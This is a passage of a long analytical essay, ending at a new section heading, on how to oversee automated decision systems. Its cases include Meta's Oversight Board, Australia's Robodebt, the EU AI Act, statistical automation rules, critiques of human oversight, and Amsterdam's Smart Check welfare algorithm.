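Members of the Board now recommend independent oversight to companies that build AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 15, 2026), Suzanne Nossel draws on her experience as a member to ask what effective oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens and told them to ignore his pleas to be released. Meta has bound itself in this way only on individual posts.

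On October 1 the Oversight Board followed with an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). In July, Yoshino and Lemos had proposed an oversight body with irrevocable funding, members from around the world serving fixed and staggered terms, and a duty to act. The body should publish its reasons, and the company should have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice. They apply these criteria to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its mission, and directors appointed by the trust form a majority of the company's board. But the trustees serve one-year terms, the trust's governing agreement is not public, and shareholders have powers to override the trust. Yoshino and Lemos also report Nossel's complaint that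 nothing enforces the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude.

These authors have an interest in other companies adopting the Board's model, since its members would be the obvious people to ask for help. Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The Board depends on a single funder, whose commitment runs to 2028.

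Most of Yoshino and Lemos's conditions are sensible, but they don't include a right to inspect the company's data or draw a sample of its decisions, perhaps because both spend their time deciding cases. Without that right, an oversight body could have secure funding, fearless members and well-argued opinions and still be unable to find out whether Meta audits its removals. The Oversight Board does see the need for better evidence at Meta. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, it says that the company's move to more advanced AI models requires more data gathering, openness about the results and independent oversight.

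### Robodebt and recommendation 17.2

A legislature can create a public authority without the operator's consent and give it the right to see files. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme recommended such a body after an automated system wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and lives only on benefits from January to June. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. The scheme would average this over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. It would then raise a debt, and she would have to disprove it, possibly with payslips several years old.

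In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a settlement of the victims' class action. He said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report recommended that the government consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making (recommendation 17.2). The body would examine the technical side of these systems and their effects, including fairness, bias and how easily people could use them.

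The case for such a body is that it could find errors the existing institutions could not see. The tribunal heard only from people who appealed. An auditor could have drawn 50 debts at random, obtained the payslips and worked out what each person had earned each fortnight. If averaging had produced a false debt in even one case in ten, the chance of finding none in 50 would have been about 0.5%. The department could have done the same, but each false debt it found would have reduced the savings the scheme was supposed to deliver.

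Independence alone would not have been enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside body that investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. Its April report said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had when it made the decisions. The problem was that this information was an annual total. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. A new auditor would need to collect its own evidence from claimants and employers rather than rely on what a department chose to hand over.

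Recommendation 17.2 is also limited. It called on the government only to "consider" such a body, and the powers it named were to monitor and audit, with no power to halt a system or change its settings.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. A year later the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting the public on a legal framework for automated decisions. As of December 2026, no new or expanded body seems to be doing this job. Parliament revived the Administrative Review Council in 2024, in the law that created a new appeal tribunal, but the Council doesn't audit algorithms.

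### The Information Commissioner and the police

Britain already has an authority that can audit the use of personal data by almost any organisation, public or private. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can audit an organisation with its agreement, compel an inspection if it refuses, and order it to stop using data unlawfully.

In June 2025 the Commissioner's office published a strategy on AI and biometrics that promised to audit police forces' use of facial recognition. In 2026 it audited five forces and made 107 recommendations.

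The Commissioner's audits examine whether an organisation has the right policies, training, records and safeguards, and whether staff follow them, so the total does not measure wrongful matches. A force that has not written down how long it keeps images can receive a recommendation even if all its matches were correct, and software that misidentifies people may be in use at a force with perfect paperwork. The 107 recommendations do show that an outsider with access found many things to correct in the five forces combined, in a field where errors harm the person who is arrested.

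These audits are a form of compliance oversight. The UK has 45 territorial police forces, so at five audits a year, each force would be audited once every nine years. A force can change its software, watch lists and match threshold many times in that period. The Commissioner's power to order changes is valuable, but between audits, someone still has to notice new problems, and that person will usually work for the police.

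### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. It makes the companies that supply and use AI responsible for daily monitoring, and lets public authorities investigate and correct them. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, decides who is eligible for public benefits, or sets the price of life and health insurance, along with many uses in policing and immigration. They do not include the ordinary moderation of social media posts.

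Under Article 72, the supplier must run a "post-market monitoring system" for as long as the product is in use. It must follow a written plan to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the product's performance, and check whether the product still meets the Act's requirements. This helps with the problem of hospitals that buy a model and never test it, because the supplier's responsibility continues after the sale. Article 73 requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory pattern of refusals could qualify.

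The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, has duties of its own under Article 26. It must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

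None of this requires a committee. A benefits agency could comply by giving the job to two trained officials with real authority. The Act also does not tell the agency to draw a random sample of its refusals, and a supplier could mostly collect reports of crashes and slow responses and still satisfy the words "actively and systematically". Six months of logs would not cover one yearly cycle of the committee described earlier.

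The Act is stronger on complaints. Anyone who thinks a company or agency has broken the rules can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. People seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can usually ask the operator to explain the system's role in the decision. The authority can demand documents and data, and under stricter conditions the source code, and it can require corrective action or take a system off the market. It has more formal power than Meta's Oversight Board or the auditor that Australia considered. But the Act doesn't oblige it to review each system's decisions year after year, so it will use that power when something prompts it to.

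The EU AI Act's duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers and operators of existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. A European benefits agency that installs its algorithm in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before the Act requires anyone to monitor it.

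## The case for fixed statistical rules in place of committee discretion

When the committee at the invented benefits agency met in September, it knew that about 350 of the 2,000 people rejected with scores between 0.80 and 0.85 had probably qualified. It could raise the threshold, ask for more data or leave the matter until next year. Supporters of fixed statistical rules want to remove that choice. People would still decide how many errors are tolerable, but they would do so before the audit. A published procedure would then use the audit data to determine which cases the software may settle alone.

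Suppose the agency had ruled in January that at most 5% of automatic rejections may be wrongful. About 500 of its 10,000 rejections, or 5%, are wrongful, so they would almost certainly fail a test that requires clear evidence of a lower rate. Without the band from 0.80 to 0.85, about 150 of the remaining 8,000 are wrongful, or 1.9%. If an audit of 500 of these found nine errors, that would be strong evidence of a rate below 5%, because at a true rate of 5% fewer than one in 1,000 such audits would find so few. Under the rule, the agency would therefore have to raise the threshold to 0.85, and could not use a tight budget as a reason to delay.

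Such a rule also reverses the burden of proof. A committee usually inherits a running system and has to find a reason to stop it. Under the rule, the software may not reject anyone until there is evidence that it rejects well, so an agency that skipped its audit of rejections would lose the right to automate them. This addresses the problem of insiders who barely look for wrongful rejections, without relying on outsiders to persuade the operator. Anyone with the data could repeat the calculation and check that the operator had followed the rule.

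### Colorado's vote audits

Colorado has applied a rule of this kind to machines since 2017. Counties that count votes by machine must check the count against the paper ballots before the result becomes official. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs* describe the process. Officials roll 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, and software uses the numbers to pick ballots at random. Boards with members from both parties read those ballots and enter the votes, and the software compares their entries with the machine's record. Closer races require checking more ballots, and the county may have to check more still if the differences shrink the winner's margin. According to Verified Voting, an election security group, the audit continues until it meets the risk limit or ends in a full hand count.

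The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) define the risk limit as the largest probability that the audit fails to detect and correct a wrong outcome. The state began with a 9% limit and has since cut it to 3%.

This covers only one of the committee's four jobs, sampling machine decisions, but the law prescribes what happens when the sample looks bad. An elected official still sets the risk limit and chooses the races the audit is based on. Elections are also an unusually easy case. Paper ballots record the right answer, which doesn't change after election day, and both parties broadly agree on what a correctly counted vote is. A fraud team may wait weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and by then the fraudsters may have changed their methods.

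### Deng's procedure

The procedure that Deng published in August 2026 tries to cope with that delay. The operator first fixes its scoring model, a list of candidate thresholds and a limit for each kind of error. In the main example, at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of automatically blocked ones may be legitimate. (Blocking is the fraud team's word for rejection.)

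Each day the system picks payments for audit at random, all with the same known probability, including payments that the software would otherwise settle alone. It uses only the audits whose true outcomes have arrived. For each candidate threshold, it counts the audits and errors in a window of past days. The operator must choose this window without looking at the errors. From these counts the system calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the audits. It then adds an allowance for drift, equal to a daily rate multiplied by the average age of the evidence. The threshold passes if the total is within the limit.

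The system then automates as much as the passing thresholds permit, using the highest one for approval and the lowest one for blocking. If no threshold passes for an action, the software is not allowed to take that action. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, the system keeps automatic approval and switches off automatic blocking. Analysts decide everything else and carry out the audits.

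The bound works as follows. If *n* audits find errors at a rate *q*, the bound is the largest rate *p*, no lower than *q*, that satisfies

*n* × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))] ≤ ln(1/δ).

The bracket measures how badly a true rate of *p* fits an observed rate of *q*, and the operator accepts a chance δ of a false pass on this test. Because the system tests many thresholds every day, it divides a total failure probability among all the tests, and each gets a very small share.

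### What past audits cannot guarantee

Fraudsters could adopt a new method today that leaves every score unchanged. Last month's audits wouldn't show it either, so the operator would find out only when the outcomes of today's payments arrived, after the software had approved them.

Deng turns this into an impossibility result. It covers any procedure that relies only on the cases and scores seen so far, the random choice of audits and the outcomes that have arrived, and that has some chance of automating some current cases. It assumes no restriction on how the missing outcomes relate to this information. The proof fills in the missing outcomes in two ways, building two possible worlds that produce the same observations with the same probabilities. In the first, none of the automated decisions is wrong, and in the second, all of them are. The procedure can't distinguish the two worlds, so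 it must act the same way in both, and any guarantee that it keeps errors within a limit below 100% is false in the second.

Neither more auditing of past decisions nor better monitoring removes this problem. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method that detects a rise in errors while controlling false alarms, but acknowledges that unpredictable shifts limit what the method can guarantee about the future. Methods that work without true outcomes need assumptions about the model's calibration, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes these assumptions as difficult to validate.

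Deng addresses this by assuming a maximum speed of drift. If this allowance is right and the audits are properly random, the chance that the procedure ever passes an action whose current error rate is over its limit is at most the total failure probability. Suppose today's error rate is above a 2% limit and has risen by at most 0.3 percentage points since the audits. The average underlying error rate at the time of the audits must then have been above 1.7%. A standard inequality bounds the chance that such audits would show few enough errors to pass, and adding these bounds over all the tests gives the total failure probability.

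### One day's record

Deng's example of a decision record uses IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. It audits 10% of payments, waits three days for outcomes and makes no allowance for drift. Of the 6,643 low-scoring payments with completed audits, 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the software could approve payments with scores up to 0.0373. No threshold passed for blocking, so analysts made every decision to block.

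The number of tests accounts for part of the gap between the observed rate and the bound. The figures imply that this test's share of the failure probability was about 1 in 2,600. A single test with a 5% chance of failure would have given a bound near 1.65%.

The software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they reviewed 24% of the total. The full data later showed that 41 of the 2,777 approved payments, or 1.48%, were fraudulent.

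Outsiders could check every step of this test, unlike Meta's claim that it already audited its removals. But the threshold passed only narrowly. The evidence was 15 days old on average, and if the operator had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been 2.06% and the threshold would have failed.

Regulators sometimes accept a result that meets its target even though the confidence interval extends below it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, partly on the basis of a trial with targets fixed in advance. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system detected 87.2% of cases, against a target of 85%. The 95% confidence interval extended down to 81.8%, so the system would have failed a rule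 that required the whole interval to clear the target. The trial was also a single test of a locked system, with no requirement to repeat it as patients changed.

*VERA-8B* (2026) describes the stricter approach in a model that assesses audit risk from company filings. The system settled 258 of 310 test filings by itself and got five of them (1.94%) wrong. Five errors in 258 are compatible with a true rate of about 4%, so the bound on the error rate didn't pass and the system issued no certificate. A committee looking only at the 1.94% might have approved it.

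### How much auditing is worthwhile

Audits provide the evidence needed for automation, but they also use staff time that automation is supposed to save. On the IEEE-CIS data with a three-day delay, Deng found that auditing 5% of payments left people reviewing 27.0% of them. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence let the software approve more. The share rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%, as audits took up more of the analysts' time. The best audit rate differed between datasets and depended on how long outcomes took to arrive.

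When there is too little evidence, staff can suddenly have to review every case. In ULB, a dataset of European card payments, people reviewed 46% of payments on average, but in at least one hour in twenty they had to review all of them. A bank might manage that for an hour, but if the benefits agency's software lost permission to approve applications, 70,000 applicants a year would join a queue built for 20,000. Their waiting would not count as an error under the rule.

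The procedure allowed automatic blocking only in the dataset of blockchain transactions. In both payment datasets, people made every rejection, so the calculation produced the same arrangement that Canada's immigration department chose as policy.

It isn't clear that Deng's procedure outperforms a simpler rule. Deng also tested thresholds that were set once, from earlier audits, and never changed. On the card payments, this fixed rule automated 88.6% of cases and did not exceed its error limit in any hour, while Deng's procedure automated 67.4% and exceeded the limit in 0.6% of hours. Those data cover only two days, though, which leaves little time for drift to make fixed thresholds less reliable. On the IEEE-CIS data, the two performed similarly.

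Deng simulated the audits and delays retrospectively on existing datasets, which contain no analysts' decisions, so the results don't show how well the analysts who receive the deferred cases would decide them.

Before looking at a fourth dataset, of synthetic applications for bank accounts, Deng predicted that a drift allowance of 10% of the error limit per month would end all automation, as a 10% allowance per period had in the other three. Instead the software went on deciding 99.2% of applications, and all ten runs contradicted the prediction. Deng concludes that operators cannot all use the same drift figure to decide when to fall back on human review. A more worrying interpretation is that the 2% error limit was easy to meet. Only about 1.3% of applications in the test months were fraudulent, so a system that approved everybody would have met it.

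### Kidneys that skip the queue

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) also uses confidence bounds to decide when software may act, but uses them to answer a different question. It presents a system that recommends which donated kidneys to offer out of priority order. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Each kidney is offered to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while one after another turns it down. Offering it out of order may save it, at the expense of the patients who were next in line.

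The system estimates the chance, *p*, that one of the first 100 patients on the list will accept a kidney. The researchers set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue, where it may go to waste, and 0.5 for needlessly removing an easy-to-place one. The average penalty is therefore 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in the queue and 0.5*p* for removing it. These are equal when *p* is two thirds, so that is the threshold for keeping a kidney in the queue.

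Two models then sort the kidneys using readable rules based on facts such as the donor's age and blood tests. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys matching it that were accepted early. The model keeps a kidney in the queue if the interval lies wholly above two thirds, removes it if the interval lies wholly below, and abstains if the interval contains two thirds. The system defers a kidney when both models abstain or they disagree, which happened with 1,393 of the 21,574 test kidneys, or 6.5%.

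That is a sensible use of deferral, since it sends people the cases where better information could change the decision. But a pass means less than it does in Deng's procedure. It shows which action does less harm on average, and that action may still be wrong very often. One rule has an interval from 50% to 66%, so most of the kidneys it covers would probably have found a taker early. The system still takes them out of the queue because the researchers treated a needless bypass as half as bad as a likely discard. For 14% of kidneys, only one of the two models gave a decision, and it matched the later outcome about 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the model. A more complex model correctly classified about 65% of those kidneys and 70% of the deferred ones.

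That complex model also stood in for the human reviewer. This study too is retrospective, so it provides an estimate of how many cases people would receive, the 6.5%, but no evidence of how they would handle them. The intervals don't account for drift either, although the share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. The researchers mixed both periods in the data for building the system and the data for testing it, so the test doesn't show how well the system would perform in a year outside those data.

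### Reading 113 rules instead of 21,574 cases

When rules are readable, people can review the rules themselves as well as individual decisions. All the decisions that the kidney system made by itself came from 113 rules, and a panel of doctors could read every one. The invented agency could have its rules read in the same way. A rule that multiplies one month's payslip by twelve would look wrong to anyone who knows seasonal work, so the agency could catch it without waiting for forty complaints or relying on a sample that happened to include a fruit packer.

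Pollack and colleagues tested this with a language model agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6, which they asked to find relevant medical literature and compare the rules with it. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. If doctors accepted all of its advice, the software could still decide on 81% of the test kidneys. The eight rules it would reverse all take kidneys out of the queue, and the reversals would keep those kidneys in. Six of the eight involved high creatinine, a sign of acute kidney injury, and the agent cited studies in which injured kidneys did about as well after transplant as others.

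The exercise is weak evidence about those rules. The researchers had told the agent to prioritise rules about creatinine for reconsideration, so it is unsurprising that it found some. They gave it no standard for choosing or rating studies, and encouraged it to be permissive about keeping and reversing rules. The agent made up its own criteria and wrote a script that dealt with most of the rules in groups. The other two reversals concern a cut-off for kidney scarring, and the researchers say the studies behind them, which covered only lower-quality kidneys, can't validate it. They present the audit as a proof of concept that has yet to be clinically validated.

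The reversals also have a problem that better instructions wouldn't fix. Under one of the eight rules, between 16% and 53% of the kidneys are accepted for one of the first 100 patients. The literature suggests that many of the rest would work if transplanted. But if surgeons keep turning them down, returning them to the queue will only give them more time to deteriorate. A reviewer has to know whether the system is meant to predict what surgeons do, as the rule does, or to reflect what they should do, which is the subject of the literature.

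### Limits and allowances

Fixed rules still require judgment, because somebody has to choose the numbers. The error limit alone can largely determine how many decisions are automated. Deng's procedure automates none of the IEEE-CIS payments with a limit of 0.1% on wrongful approvals, and 84% of them with a limit of 2%. A limit on the number of errors may also fail to account for their size. Among the card payments that the software approved, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments.

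The drift allowance is harder to set, because Deng's theorem shows that the data can't determine it. Deng simulated actions whose true error rate was slightly over the limit. The procedure passed them up to 99.96% of the time when the operator allowed for no drift, up to 61% when it allowed for half the true drift, and 4% with the correct allowance. Too large an allowance is safe but nearly useless, because at one and a half times the true drift the procedure also refused almost every action that was within the limit. Past data were too sparse to show what the correct allowance was. An operator keen to automate can therefore choose a small allowance and still get a certificate that looks as rigorous as any other.

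A rule can also pass on average and fail for a particular group, as it would for the seasonal workers. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many audited cases are needed to test groups separately. Suppose the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%. For an 80% chance of passing, one group needs 179 audited cases, while fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in all. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each, or about 670,000 in all, but the invented agency gets only 100,000 applications a year. It would have to merge some groups, and whoever chose which groups to merge could hide the seasonal workers among people with steady jobs.

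Fixed statistical rules move discretion to an earlier stage, when officials set the limits. This is still an improvement, because the officials don't yet know which results the limits will produce, and critics can challenge a published number more easily than a committee's case-by-case judgment.

### Deciding what counts as an error

The most harmful mistake in designing a statistical rule is counting the wrong thing. In 2017 Australia's Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts raised by Robodebt were accurate, given the information the department held. A statistical rule that defined error the same way would have certified the scheme, making it harder to criticise.

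SNAP, the American food aid program, shows what can happen when a government ties money to a one-sided definition. Caseworkers make the decisions, not algorithms, but the rule is fixed. Reviewers check a sample of cases in each state. Under a July 2025 law, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. The USDA (2026), which runs SNAP, put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%.

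That rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that received benefits, but not eligible households that a state turned away. The USDA measures mistakes in denials and terminations separately, and FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the national rate for 2024 as 43.81%. That figure includes procedural errors, such as a defective notice, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the households denied or terminated were eligible. A state faces no comparable penalty for a bad result on this measure, and can improve its official error rate by refusing people whose income is hard to verify.

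Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), who write for a think tank that opposes the law, say in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that some states have made it harder for eligible people to get benefits. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that the number of people on SNAP fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, even as unemployment rose slightly. The same law also cut SNAP in other ways, so the error rule can't explain the whole fall.

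The law also gives states with error rates of 13.33% or more at least an extra year before they have to pay. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and, by Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimate, may now owe about $100 million for fiscal year 2028. If it had made no progress, it would have owed nothing that year, an absurd result that a committee with any discretion would have noticed.

When decisions are automatic, Deng's procedure avoids SNAP's main mistake by limiting wrongful blocks as well as wrongful approvals. But it sets no such limits on analysts' decisions, so an agency could meet both targets by deferring every doubtful applicant to analysts who then refuse nearly all of them.

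## The case against relying on oversight

Suppose a newspaper reports that the invented benefits agency wrongly turns away about 500 people a year. The agency can reply that a committee audits its software every January, that caseworkers decide the doubtful cases, and that anyone can complain. Even if all of this is true, the 500 people still go without benefits. Sceptics worry that the public will accept the reply anyway. They also expect the agency to blame a caseworker when something goes wrong, and they think that with so much checking going on, nobody will ask whether software should reject applicants at all.

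### Ben Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

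An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". Twelve of the policies let people ask for human review after a decision, but by then it has already hurt them, and many won't know they can ask.

A clerk with discretion can disagree with the automated advice, but Green cites a large body of research suggesting that people use this power badly, following wrong advice and overruling good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores were low enough for release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

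The policies that call for meaningful involvement generally require a reviewer who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green doubts that the last two are achievable. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's recommendations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't remove it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a basic difficulty, which is that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then asks a person to check the machine.

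Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight still makes people comfortable with bad algorithms. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it insisted that judges use their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to have one that isn't allowed to change any. The court's faith in judges let it avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to use.

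Oversight also gives an agency somebody to blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when criticized, called it only a "second opinion". After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he said the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had done a poor job, but the chief and the companies had given him that software.

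### Green's alternative

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For anything else with high stakes, the agency would have to argue in writing that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual judgment. Comparing an applicant's income with a fixed limit might qualify, but deciding whether her hardship justifies an exception probably would not. If the agency wanted staff to oversee the algorithm, it would have to run experiments to test whether they could, and plan how to monitor their oversight afterwards.

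The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 law requires city departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

Green calls this "institutional oversight", so he is not against oversight in general. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, and he expressly distinguishes it from bodies such as people's councils and public task forces. His evidence therefore applies to people like the caseworkers who handle the invented agency's 20,000 deferred applications, and much less to a committee that has weeks to review a sample of files.

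His worry about false comfort applies to committees and to his own proposal. An agency can deflect blame more easily when an elected council has approved its algorithm than when it merely employs a reviewer.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, seven how people and machines work together, and three how people behave. Like Green, the EDPS mostly has in mind a person who can step in before a decision takes effect.

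One assumption is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. The invented agency relies on this, but an unusual case can still get an extreme score. If the fruit packer with the good August payslip scores 0.95, no caseworker will open her file.

Relying on oversight also assumes that the people checking have the authority to change anything. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked and had little training or guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, the closest thing to a standing committee among the cases the EDPS lists,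 but the group had no power to alter the algorithm.

The EDPS also doubts that reviewers will have the right intentions, and cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre on 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, and others from software that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Committee members who work for the operator may therefore review files with great care and still decide them as their employer would like.

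High agreement with an algorithm is hard to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. They may have been deferring to it, or it may usually have been right. To tell which, someone would have to look at the cases where it was wrong.

The EDPS still supports oversight, and recommends outside audits, carefully designed samples and second reviewers. It also takes up a proposal by the scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", under which overseers would serve limited terms, decide in groups, publish how they work and answer to the courts. A committee designed this way would have several of the features that supporters of an independent board want.

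### Audits as cover

Audits can give false comfort too. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the think tank German Marshall Fund, uses the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that let a company claim credit for standards it may not meet. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it in several cases during the same period. Such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, so a company with modest goals can do well.

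HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, even though the document was meant to reassure the public.

The German Marshall Fund also discusses the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned and published in 2020. This is a weaker example of cover, because the auditors criticised the company harshly over 89 pages and the headlines were damaging. But nothing obliged Facebook to act, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all.

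One can test whether an audit only protects the operator from criticism by asking, before it begins, what result would make the operator stop using the system. If nobody can answer, the operator can describe almost any finding as a first step toward improvement. When the city of Amsterdam tested an algorithm on welfare applicants, it had decided in advance what result would make it stop.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

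In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, which would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already did this job, and by the city's figures more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check could not reject anybody, but investigators could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, which might delay her payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases.

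The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported by three news organisations, describes how the city consulted widely on the project. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise the city on behalf of people on welfare, did not approve it. Its members got the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the project. They argued that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

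The city carried on with the model, which it had trained on 3,400 past investigations. When the city ran it on recent applications, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

These comparisons depend on a choice about what to count. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch ones by the second. If the two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing one gap will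 widen another. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That seems reasonable, but it is a political choice, and any committee that audited the model would have had to make it too.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. For people with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases where investigators had found a problem and more to cases where they had found nothing. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This almost closed the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged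 applications better than staff did.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

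Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold, a score of 0.56, was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the bias was harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

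Staff wanted perhaps another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

### Did oversight fail in Amsterdam?

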